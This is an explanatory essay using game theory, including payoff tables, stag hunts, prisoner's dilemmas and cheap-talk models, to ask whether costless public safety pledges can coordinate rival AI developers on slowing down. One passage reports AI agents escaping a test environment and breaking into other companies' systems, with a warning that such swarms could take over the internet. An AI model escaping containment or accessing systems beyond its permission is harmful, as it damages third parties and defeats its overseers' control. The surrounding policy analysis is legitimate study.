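# Whether costless public safety pledges can coordinate rival AI developers on mutual restraint

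## Pledges, cheap talk and the stag hunt

AI developers sometimes promise in public to hold back for the sake of safety, for example by delaying a model or keeping a safeguard that slows them down. They often make the promise conditional on rivals holding back too. In a blog post of June 4, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic also wrote, as quoted in Lawfare, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so as well. In September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff that the company might slow down and look for coordination with other labs, according to the Free Press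 Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. A rival that hears such an announcement has to decide whether to believe it and whether to slow down too.

A rival that trusts a pledge takes a risk, because if it slows down and the other company carries on, it gives up its market position and the world is little safer. Developers use the same reasoning to explain why they attach conditions to their own pledges. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified its February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, mainly by citing a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. No treaty obliges the others to accept the same limits. Even the more forthcoming pledges of autumn 2026 reflect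 this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to only one step of a three-step plan unilaterally and made the other two depend on coordination.

A pledge here means a public statement by a developer about what it will do on safety. It is unbonded if the developer faces no penalty set in advance for breaking it. Anthropic's June sentence is an example. The company forecasts its own conduct, and if the forecast turns out wrong, it may suffer some embarrassment but no penalty set in advance.

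Economists call messages of this sort cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". "Nonverifiable" means that nobody can look inside a company and check its intentions when it speaks. (Anthropic's word "verifiable" refers to what its rivals actually do later.) "Cheap" means that sending the message does not itself alter anyone's payoffs. The listener may still act on the message, and that can change everyone's payoffs, including the speaker's. For example, a company benefits if its pledge persuades a rival to slow down.

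### Four payoffs

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the choices open to them, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. In practice, several companies build frontier models, and they make decisions over years while watching one another. A game with two developers, each choosing once without first seeing the other's choice, is enough to show the basic ideas. Each can choose restraint, which means keeping its safeguards or its current pace, or racing, which means dropping safeguards or speeding up to get ahead.

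A payoff here is a number representing how much a player wants an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about. For an AI company, that includes revenue, market position and whatever weight its leaders put on avoiding a disaster, so its payoffs can't be read directly from its accounts. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the work of that year's two economics laureates, notes in a footnote that if payoffs were only sums of money, a perfectly rational player might pass up the larger sum out of concern for the other player.

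Four letters are enough to describe the game from one developer's side. The rival faces the same table with the roles swapped.

| | Rival chooses restraint | Rival chooses racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses restraint** | *a* | *c* |
| **Developer chooses racing** | *b* | *d* |

Each developer gets *a* if both hold back and *d* if both race. If only one races, it gets *b* and its rival gets *c*.

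A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player gains by switching alone. To find the equilibria, we hold the rival's choice fixed and compare the two entries in that column, which are *a* and *b* if the rival shows restraint and *c* and *d* if it races.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does (*b* is above *a*, and *d* is above *c*), although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (*a* is above *d*). Farrell and Rabin give an example in which two people choose how hard to work on a joint project. In the notation used here, the payoffs are *a* = 7, *b* = 8, *c* = 5 and *d* = 6. Slacking gives each person one more point whatever the other does, so both slack and get 6 instead of the 7 they would each get if both worked hard. Promising to work hard doesn't help, because even a listener who believed the promise would do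 better by slacking.

The stag hunt changes one of the two comparisons. *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication* (Crawford, 2017) quotes the passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* that gave the game its name. In Rousseau's example, a party of hunters can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post. But if a hare comes within reach of one of them, he will chase it and care very little that his companions lose their prey.

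In a stag hunt, *a* is greater than *b* and *d* is greater than *c*, with *a* greater than *d* as before. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, and racing is still the best reply to racing. The standard payoffs come from Robert Aumann's chapter *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Each cell below lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival chooses restraint | Rival chooses racing |
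|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses restraint** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Developer chooses racing** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 9 by holding back and 8 by racing, so it holds back. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by holding back and 7 by racing, so it races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one will occur.

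In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer is tempted to race even when it is certain that its rival will hold back, whereas in the stag hunt its only reason to race is the fear that it alone will hold back. A racing developer in the stag hunt still prefers a restrained rival, because it gets 8 if the rival holds back and 7 if the rival races. Aumann's argument against trusting pledges depends on this difference.

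Thomas Schelling, the other 2005 laureate, worked on games like this during the nuclear arms race. In the Academy's version, two generals each choose between war and peace. Mutual peace gives each of them 4 and mutual war gives each 2. A general who attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3, and the neighbour gets 0. Each would choose peace if he were sure the other would too. Schelling thought that rational players who knew each other's payoffs would most plausibly end up at peace, though not all game theorists agree. But he also thought that a little nervousness could spread and end the peace. He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar simply to leave, yet each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

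### How sure a developer has to be

Schelling's nervousness can be put into numbers. Suppose the developer assigns probability *p* to its rival's restraint. If it holds back, it expects *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If it races, it expects *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Restraint is at least as good a choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* ≥ *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Collecting the terms for each of the rival's choices gives

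*p*(*a* − *b*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*)

On the left is what the developer gains by matching a restrained rival, weighted by the chance of meeting one. On the right is what it loses by holding back against a racing rival, weighted by the chance of that. Moving the *p* terms to one side and dividing through gives

*p* ≥ (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*))

The fraction on the right is the critical belief, the minimum probability of the rival's restraint that makes restraint the developer's best choice. With Aumann's numbers it is 7 / (1 + 7), or 7/8. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports an experiment on Aumann's game and gives the same figure.

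That is a demanding standard, because a developer could think its rival very probably sincere and still expect to do better by racing. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, it expects 4.5 from holding back itself and 7.5 from racing. At 80 per cent, racing is still better, by 7.8 to 7.2. At 90 per cent, holding back is slightly better, by 8.1 to 7.9.

A prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, so restraint is never the better choice, however confident a developer is in its rival. Because *a* − *b* is negative, the left side of the second inequality is never above zero, and the right side is never below it. The two sides are never both zero at the same value of *p*, so the left side is always smaller than the right.

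Because the formula uses only two payoff differences, stag hunts that look alike can require very different degrees of trust. Two of the games below are variants from Charness, and one of these has its payoffs divided by ten to match Aumann's scale.

| Game | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's game | 9 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7/8 |
| Charness, milder loss | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2/3 |
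| Charness, almost no loss | 9 | 8 | 6.9 | 7 | 1/11 |
| War and peace (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

The first three rows differ only in *c*, the payoff of the player who holds back alone. Raising *c* from 0 to 5 lowers the required confidence from seven-eighths to two-thirds. At 6.9, just below the payoff from mutual racing, a one-in-eleven chance of the rival's restraint is enough. For AI developers, the loss from misplaced trust can therefore matter as much as the amount of trust. A company that would find out within days that its rival was racing, and could speed up again, has a higher *c* than one that would find out after a year.

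### The better outcome and the safer bet

Mutual restraint is the payoff-dominant equilibrium of Aumann's game, meaning that it gives each player a higher payoff than mutual racing does, 9 against 7. Mutual racing is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the better bet for a player unsure what the other will do. Crawford explains risk dominance by the range of beliefs that favours each choice. In Aumann's game, racing is the better choice as long as *p*, the probability a player gives to the rival's restraint, is below 7/8. This threshold is called the critical belief. In a symmetric game with two choices, racing is risk-dominant if the critical belief is above one half, and restraint is risk-dominant if it is below. A player with no idea what the rival will do, who therefore treats both choices as equally likely, plays the risk-dominant choice.

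Payoff dominance and risk dominance can favor the same outcome. In the row of the table with a critical belief of 1/11, mutual restraint is both the better outcome and the safer choice, so a developer would hardly need a pledge from its rival to restrain itself. Theorists have disagreed about cases like Aumann's, where the two conflict. In their 1988 general theory of how players select among equilibria, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave payoff dominance priority. By 1995 Harsanyi had changed his mind. Charness quotes him as saying that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

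Aumann's game has a third equilibrium, in which each player randomises and holds back with probability 7/8. This probability equals the critical belief because it makes the other player indifferent between the two choices, and therefore willing to randomise. Crawford sets this equilibrium aside as arguably irrelevant to how people behave, but it does mark a tipping point. A developer should hold back if it is more than 7/8 confident that its rival will, and race if it is less confident.

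### What a pledge could change

A cheap-talk pledge does not change the payoffs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It can affect the rival's choice only by raising *p*, the rival's confidence that the speaker will hold back. In Aumann's game, it would have to raise *p* to at least 7/8.

Sincerity alone does not secure mutual restraint between two developers. Whether each holds back depends on how far it trusts the other, so each has to estimate both the other's good faith and the other's trust in it. A conditional pledge, which holds only if others show restraint too, illustrates this problem. Two companies can each sincerely promise to slow down once the other does, and still keep racing while each waits for the other to slow down first.

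Economists have held two opposed expectations about whether talk can break that deadlock, and Farrell and Rabin describe both. The first is that players who can communicate will settle on an equilibrium, and on the one that is better for both of them. The second is that talk changes nothing, because a speaker who faces no penalty for lying has no incentive to tell the truth. Aumann used a more careful argument to reach a similar conclusion about his own game, that an agreement on the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

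## Working out which game the developers are playing

Talk can help rivals settle on an equilibrium only if the game has more than one, which is true of the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. To tell which game the developers face, we have to compare *a*, a developer's payoff from holding back when its rival does too, with *b*, its payoff from racing when its rival holds back.

Public discussion often skips this comparison. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace AI development, saying "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Those two claims imply that *a*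 is above *d* and *d* is above *c*, but both orderings also hold in a stag hunt.

Remarks by company heads are not much more help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. Amodei ranked mutual restraint above mutual racing, as players in both games do. Hassabis came closer to comparing *a* with *b*, though someone can sincerely advocate a general pause and still feel tempted to break it.

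The pace of development doesn't settle which game the developers are playing either. AI Impacts points out on its blog that many people building AI very fast is different from a game in which going very fast is the best selfish move. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so two companies racing as fast as they can could be in either game.

### What lies behind the four payoffs

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) break the payoffs down into a prize, a chance of winning it and a shared harm. Their players are countries, but the arithmetic is the same for companies.

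Two players are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most economic and military work. Each chooses either a baseline speed or a faster one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI receives a prize *F*, and the other receives a smaller amount *S*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower player's chance drops below one half, to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *H*, whoever wins.

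Treating the baseline speed as restraint and the faster one as racing gives these payoffs:

| Payoff | Value |
|---|---|
| *a* (both hold back) | ½*F* + ½*S* |
| *b* (races alone) | (1 − *x*)*F* + *xS* − *H* |
| *c* (holds back alone) | *xF* + (1 − *x*)*S* − *H* |
| *d* (both race) | ½*F* + ½*S* − *H* |

Subtracting *a* from *b* leaves (½ − *x*)(*F* − *S*) − *H*. The first term, *G*, is the extra prize a player can expect from being the faster of the two. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *G* is larger than *H* and a stag hunt if *H* is larger. The difference *d* − *c* is also *G*, so the formula for the critical belief reduces to *G*/*H*.

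Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a lone cautious developer wins a quarter of the time. Then *G* is a quarter of 80, or 20. A harm of 10 leaves the developers in a prisoner's dilemma. A harm of 30 puts them in a stag hunt with a critical belief of 2/3. A harm of 50 lowers the critical belief to 2/5, which makes restraint the safer choice as well as the better outcome. The game becomes a stag hunt once the harm exceeds 20, the value of the better odds that speed gives a developer, which is well below the full prize of 100.

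For a company, the gap between *F* and *S* consists of customers, revenue and influence over industry standards, and it could be very large. Axios estimated that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depended on expectations about AI in July 2026. *H* is much harder to estimate, and most of the disagreement about the structure of the race comes from different estimates of it.

The model also assumes that one developer racing is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If a second racer adds a lot of danger, *d* can fall below *c*, and a developer would then hold back even if its rival races.

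The same companies may also be playing different games in different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses classic games to study AI safety risks, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. On that view, rivals could more easily persuade one another to run the same safety tests than to delay their next models.

### The case for a stag hunt

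Early formal work on AI races left little room for a stag hunt. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that decide how much safety to give up for speed. The risk of disaster in their model depends on the teams' capability, their enmity and what they know of one another's progress, and knowing more about a rival can increase that risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe four "worlds" and find two of them in that model, one where everyone prefers to pause and one where everyone races. They get a stag hunt, which they call the world of trust, by giving states a simple choice between pausing and racing and by letting a catastrophe be worse than losing to a rival.

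The main argument for that ranking is that the winner is also exposed to the dangers of what it has built. Katzke and Futerman (2025) apply this argument to the United States and China in *The Manhattan Trap*. A state has a strong reason to race only if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give it a decisive military advantage. But a system that could overpower every army would also be the worst one to lose control of, and a rival that saw it coming might attack first or steal it. The dangers therefore grow with the military advantage. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

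They also show how easily states in that position could end up racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds it if the United States holds back. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds. With that 10 per cent risk, and ignoring any gain from winning, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

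This reasoning applies only partly to companies. A company that falls behind can't respond with a military strike, but the danger of losing control remains. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, with damage potentially in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Damage on that scale would also harm others besides the company that caused it.

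Fudenberg and Koh model companies rather than states. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms weighs the percentage gain in future profits from a little more development against the added risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise future profits by 3 per cent and carry a 1 per cent risk of ending them for good, a firm continues even if its rival has stopped. At a 5 per cent risk, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

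*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has a second model, in which firms can speed up and slow down repeatedly. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the most advanced AI model gets ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. When it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

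One of their illustrations falls in the middle range. If its rival keeps racing, a leading firm gets a value of 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races. By their formulas, two firms that start level and both keep pace with safety get 0.40 each. Each firm gives up a sizeable gain to avoid the small loss from slowing down alone.

Cooperation may also raise *a* directly. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), argue that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race because countries can gain more by working together on policy, governance and trade. Their argument is weaker for companies selling competing products to the same customers.

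### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

People who favour racing usually argue that a lead would be decisive. On this view, the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, so each side does best by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view and rejects it. Anthropic applies a version of the argument to countries in its scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, saying that democracies must lead in AI development.

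The value of a lead is debatable. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the leader would lead in, by how much and for how long. A benchmark lead may vanish with the next model release, and military power also depends on factories, energy and supply chains. If leads are short-lived, *F* is not far above *S*, and a smaller harm is enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt.

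A developer's leaders may also discount the danger, either because they think disaster is unlikely or because they count only the harm to their own company. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to society's losses. A firm that cares less about the distant future is also more inclined to race.

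If developers think the danger is low enough, they no longer want a deal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. Two players who both develop safely throughout the race earn 59 each. Two who both develop unsafely would earn 68 each if there were no risk, but a chance of losing everything reduces their expected earnings in proportion. Mutual restraint is therefore better only if that chance is above 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Below that, both players do better when both develop unsafely, so a pledge of mutual restraint would not benefit them.

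Developers may race even if they believe AGI is a bad bet. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed.

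Developers outside the deal pose a different problem. Suppose two American companies hold back while a third developer, perhaps in China, races and causes the same harm anyway. *H* is then subtracted from all four payoffs, including *a*. The gain from racing alone becomes *G*, which is always positive, and mutual restraint no longer makes either company safer.

How long two companies can ignore outsiders depends on how far ahead they are. Bauschard reports Amodei's view that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a deal among American companies could gain some time but would leave much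 of the danger in place.

### Turning a dilemma into a stag hunt

Developers can change some of these payoffs themselves. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, proposed turning collective action problems into situations where cooperation is rational and requires less trust. Penalties for breaking a promise can do this, as can a matching clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable system without them.

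Two developers might each get 90 points from mutual restraint (*a*), 120 from racing alone (*b*), 10 from holding back alone (*c*) and 70 if both race (*d*). Racing alone beats mutual restraint by 30 points, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If both adopt a matching clause, a developer that races alone gets only 80, because its rival soon races too. A developer that holds back alone gets 50, because it can soon start racing. The table also shows what happens if only one of these two payoffs changes.

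| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Game | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 90 | 120 | 10 | 70 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| Clause changes *b* and *c* | 90 | 80 | 50 | 70 | Stag hunt | 2/3 |
| Only *b* falls | 90 | 80 | 10 | 70 | Stag hunt | 6/7 |
| Only *c* rises | 90 | 120 | 50 | 70 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |

The critical belief is 20 / (10 + 20), or 2/3, with the full clause, and 60 / (10 + 60), or 6/7, if *c* stays at 10. Cutting *b* below 90 creates the second equilibrium. Raising *c* makes that equilibrium easier to reach but can't create it alone.

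The result depends heavily on speed. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, and the restrained developer takes a fraction *f* of the year to notice a breach and respond, after which both race. Then

*b* = 120*f* + 70(1 − *f*) = 70 + 50*f*

*c* = 10*f* + 70(1 − *f*) = 70 − 60*f*

If the response takes a fifth of the year, about ten weeks, *b* is 80 and *c* is 58. The example sets *c* at 50 instead, to allow for customers who never come back. If those customers stay with the racer and add the same 8 points to its payoff, *b* is 88 and the critical belief rises to 10/11. If the response takes more than two-fifths of the year, about five months, *b* rises above 90 and the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

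Companies use models internally before releasing them, so a clause that depends on a rival's release doesn't cover models still in internal use. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is moderate, firms can sustain mutual restraint only if the time between building a model and revealing it stays below a certain limit. Beyond that limit, a firm can build up a lead that its rival's response doesn't erase. Embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with employee-like access, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress.

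In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can also make firms less willing to stop first, because they lose less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped.

The example also assumes there is time to respond. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, any of which might produce AGI and end the game. The threat of matching a rival's acceleration works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, a developer that breaks its pledge has less to fear from retaliation.

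### When developers see different games

Two companies in the same race can disagree about which game they are playing, because each makes its own judgment of the harm and the prize. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of its builders. If a developer believes this and trusts its own methods more than its rival's, it will see less danger in its racing alone than the rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "Saviour's Trap", in which players differ over how likely their own systems are to go wrong.

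The developers' positions in the race also matter. In subversion, the fourth world Roussel and colleagues describe, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level, the temptation to cut corners is strongest and both tend to race.

A disagreement of this kind limits what a pledge can achieve. Suppose a developer in the worked example's stag hunt thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race regardless. Its confidence in the rival's restraint then can't exceed 3/4, however convincing the rival is about its plans. If the developer's critical belief is 2/3, it can still hold back, but only if it is at least 8/9 sure that a rival in a stag hunt would do the same. If its critical belief is 6/7, it races whatever the rival promises.

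Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium in their model ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end. A developer could reassure a doubtful rival only by convincing it that the developer would not gain from racing alone, but a developer that would gain has good reason to make the same claim.

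## Whether a pledge tells a rival anything

A rival can learn something from a pledge only if a developer that meant to race would be less likely to make it than one that meant to hold back. Suppose the rival starts out with confidence *q* that the developer will hold back. A developer that will hold back always pledges to do so, and one that will race makes the same pledge with probability *s*. By Bayes' rule, the rival's confidence after hearing the pledge is

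*p* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*)

If racers never pledge restraint, *s* is 0 and the rival can be certain that a developer that pledges is not a racer. If racers always pledge, *s* is 1, *p* equals *q*, and the rival learns nothing. In Aumann's game, where a developer needs a confidence of 7/8, a rival that starts at even odds will hold back only if at most one racer in seven would pledge. With a critical belief of 2/3, the limit rises to one in two. Aumann argued that every racer in his game would pledge.

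### Aumann's argument

Aumann's chapter *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* makes the case with a story about two players, Alice and Bob, which Demichelis and Weibull (2008) quote at length in *Language, Meaning and Games*. Alice is cautious and would race if there were no agreement. She and Bob agree that both will hold back, and then each chooses alone.

Alice is about to hold back, but she realizes that Bob may not trust her. If he doesn't, he will race despite the agreement but still want her to hold back, because he would then get 8 instead of 7. If he does trust her and holds back himself, he also wants her to hold back, because he gets 9 instead of 0. Bob therefore wants her to hold back whatever he is planning, so he would have made the agreement either way, and Alice has learned nothing about his plans. Bob can reason the same way about her. So she races, as she would have done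 without an agreement.

If its rival holds back rather than races, a developer that plans restraint gains *a* − *c*, and one that plans to race gains *b* − *d*. In Aumann's game, these gains are 9 and 1. The second is much smaller, but because a pledge is costless, any gain is reason enough to make one. The argument depends only on *b* being greater than *d*, which is Aumann's condition.

Suppose two companies each spend eight weeks testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release, and one of them has privately decided to skip the tests. That company will launch eight weeks ahead if its rival keeps testing, but at the same time if its rival skips the tests too. It therefore promises to test, hoping that its rival will. A company that really intends to test makes the same promise, because it doesn't want to be the only one delayed. The rival therefore can't tell from the promise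 whether the company will test.

A rival could believe a developer that said it would race, since a developer that planned restraint would never want its rival to race. But a developer that plans to race has nothing to gain by saying so.

### Self-committing and self-signalling pledges

Farrell and Rabin use two terms to separate the strengths of such a pledge from its weakness. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to honour it once the listener believed it, which for a pledge of restraint means that *a* is above *b*. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, which in these games requires *b* to be no higher than *d*.

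| Game | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project (prisoner's dilemma) | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | No | No |
| War and peace | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Aumann's game | 9 | 8 | 0 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Aumann's game with *b* cut to 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 7 | Yes | Yes |

A pledge of restraint always fails both tests in a prisoner's dilemma, because *b* > *a* > *d*. In a stag hunt, it always passes the first test but may fail the second. Aumann's argument does not apply in the bottom row, where a developer that races prefers its rival to race too.

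Such preferences are possible. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, give the example of two firms that do business together and are deciding whether to upgrade their software. A firm that keeps the old version may be worse off if its partner upgrades, so it has no reason to persuade its partner to upgrade. Similarly, an AI company that drops a safeguard while its rival keeps it may look reckless by comparison and lose cautious customers or attract a regulator's attention. If those losses outweighed its head start, *b* would fall below *d*.

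Neither route to a stag hunt in the previous section achieves this. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a developer that races suffers the shared harm *H* whether or not its rival races too, so *H* cancels out of *b* − *d* and leaves only the positive term *G*, the value of the better odds that speed brings. In the matching-clause example, *b* exceeds *d* by 50*f*, where *f* is the fraction of the year the rival takes to respond, so the gain from deceiving a rival shrinks with a faster response but disappears only if the response is instant. A large shared harm or a matching clause can therefore make a pledge self-committing and still leave it open to Aumann's objection.

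Farrell and Rabin find the same pattern in price-fixing. One of two competing firms proposes that both cut output to raise prices, and that each return to normal output if the other cheats. The proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about future profits. It isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat still profits while its rival cuts output. It would be self-signalling if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to cooperate. A rival's threat to resume racing is therefore too weak to make an AI developer's pledge self-signalling, since it only brings back the race that would have happened anyway.

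### Replies to Aumann

Joseph Farrell had already written in 1988, in a passage that Charness quotes, that it matters whether a player chooses a move before or after choosing a message. He found the criticism compelling when the move comes first, but thought matters were "rather unclear" when the message does.

A developer that has already decided to race may gain by pledging restraint and can't lose by it. One that hasn't decided may pledge first, then choose based on how it thinks its rival probably took the pledge. Pledging before choosing doesn't by itself defeat Aumann's argument, though, because his Alice and Bob also choose after they have agreed. Alice races because she already expects distrust when she chooses.

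A company may decide what to do before or after it makes a pledge. A company that promises to delay its next model may already have set a launch date, and its rivals have reason to suspect that it has. When it promises to act a certain way if some future model proves dangerous, it may not yet have decided what it would do. Farrell's point therefore gives rivals somewhat more reason to listen to the promise about the future model.

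Farrell and Rabin reply that the pledge is self-committing. If a developer expects its rival to believe the pledge, it gets a payoff of 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it, so it keeps its word. The rival knows this and therefore has reason to believe the pledge. Charness judges both views internally consistent, because the answer depends on what each player expects the other to believe.

In Aumann's game, if the rival holds back only when it believes the pledge, the developer will keep its word only if it is at least 7/8 sure of being believed. The rival therefore has to judge both whether the developer is honest and how confident the developer is of being believed.

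Pledges look more promising when a developer loses less by holding back alone. In Charness's version with a milder loss, the developer needs to be only two-thirds sure of being believed. Aumann's argument applies equally to both versions, since *b* and *d* are the same in each, but by Farrell and Rabin's reasoning a pledge should be easier to believe in the milder version.

Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still help considerably to bring players to mutual restraint. They note that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, even though an invitation to fix prices is not self-signalling. Legislators evidently think such talk works. The comparison is encouraging for AI pledges, but firms that fix prices can often see within weeks whether a partner has cheated, while an AI developer may not learn for months what its rival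 is training.

Another weakness in Aumann's argument is its assumption about Alice's initial beliefs. Crawford suggests that Aumann assumes players already have a particular equilibrium in mind, when the whole problem is that they are uncertain which one will occur. He adds that few people would assume a pledge influences no one. A small influence can be enough for a player close to the threshold. A rival in Aumann's game that starts out 86 per cent confident needs only another 1.5 percentage points. By the formula at the start of this section, a pledge adds that much if one racer in eight would refuse to make a false pledge. If the rival starts at 50 per cent, six racers in seven would have to refuse.

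### Why listeners can always ignore talk

If a rival ignores every announcement, a developer gains nothing by matching its words to its plans and might as well say anything. And if its words have no connection with its plans, the rival is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin explain that every game with cheap talk has one, even a game in which two friends want to have dinner together and one names the restaurant.

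Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd in a case like the dinner, where the friends share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. By this test, the friend who names a restaurant is easy to believe. In Aumann's game, a developer that intends to race also has a reason to pledge restraint, so the test doesn't tell its rival whether to believe the pledge.

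Crawford excludes babbling and considers only equilibria in which players understand messages literally, whether or not they believe them. When one player speaks in Aumann's game, two such equilibria remain. The speaker either announces restraint and holds back or announces racing and races. Equilibrium theory can't determine which one occurs without further assumptions about how people use language, how far ahead they think, how much they dislike lying or what they know about each other's payoffs.

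### What a shared language adds

*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) analyzes games in which the players share a language and know that they do. One player sends a message, and then both choose their actions. The listener may follow the message or ignore it, but can't take it to mean its opposite. Lo then removes every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and repeats the process with the strategies that remain.

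Lo's example is an investment game, with investing treated here as restraint. A speaker who will hold back gets *a* = 2 if the listener holds back and *c* = −1 if the listener races. A speaker who will race gets *b* = 1 if the listener holds back and *d* = 0 if the listener races. Both kinds of speaker do better if the listener holds back, so neither has any reason to announce racing. Once Lo removes that announcement, every speaker pledges restraint and the listener learns nothing. The process stops there, with every combination of choices still possible.

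If *b* were −1, a speaker who planned to race would want the listener to race too. Pledging restraint and then racing would never be better for the speaker than announcing racing, and would sometimes be worse, so Lo's procedure would remove it. The listener could then trust the pledge. The speaker, foreseeing this, would pledge restraint and keep the pledge, for a payoff of 2. Lo proves that talk always leads to the speaker's preferred coordinated outcome in games of this kind, where a statement is both self-committing and self-signalling.

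The result supports a narrower claim than Aumann's. Without self-signalling, a shared language can't guarantee mutual restraint, but mutual restraint is still possible.

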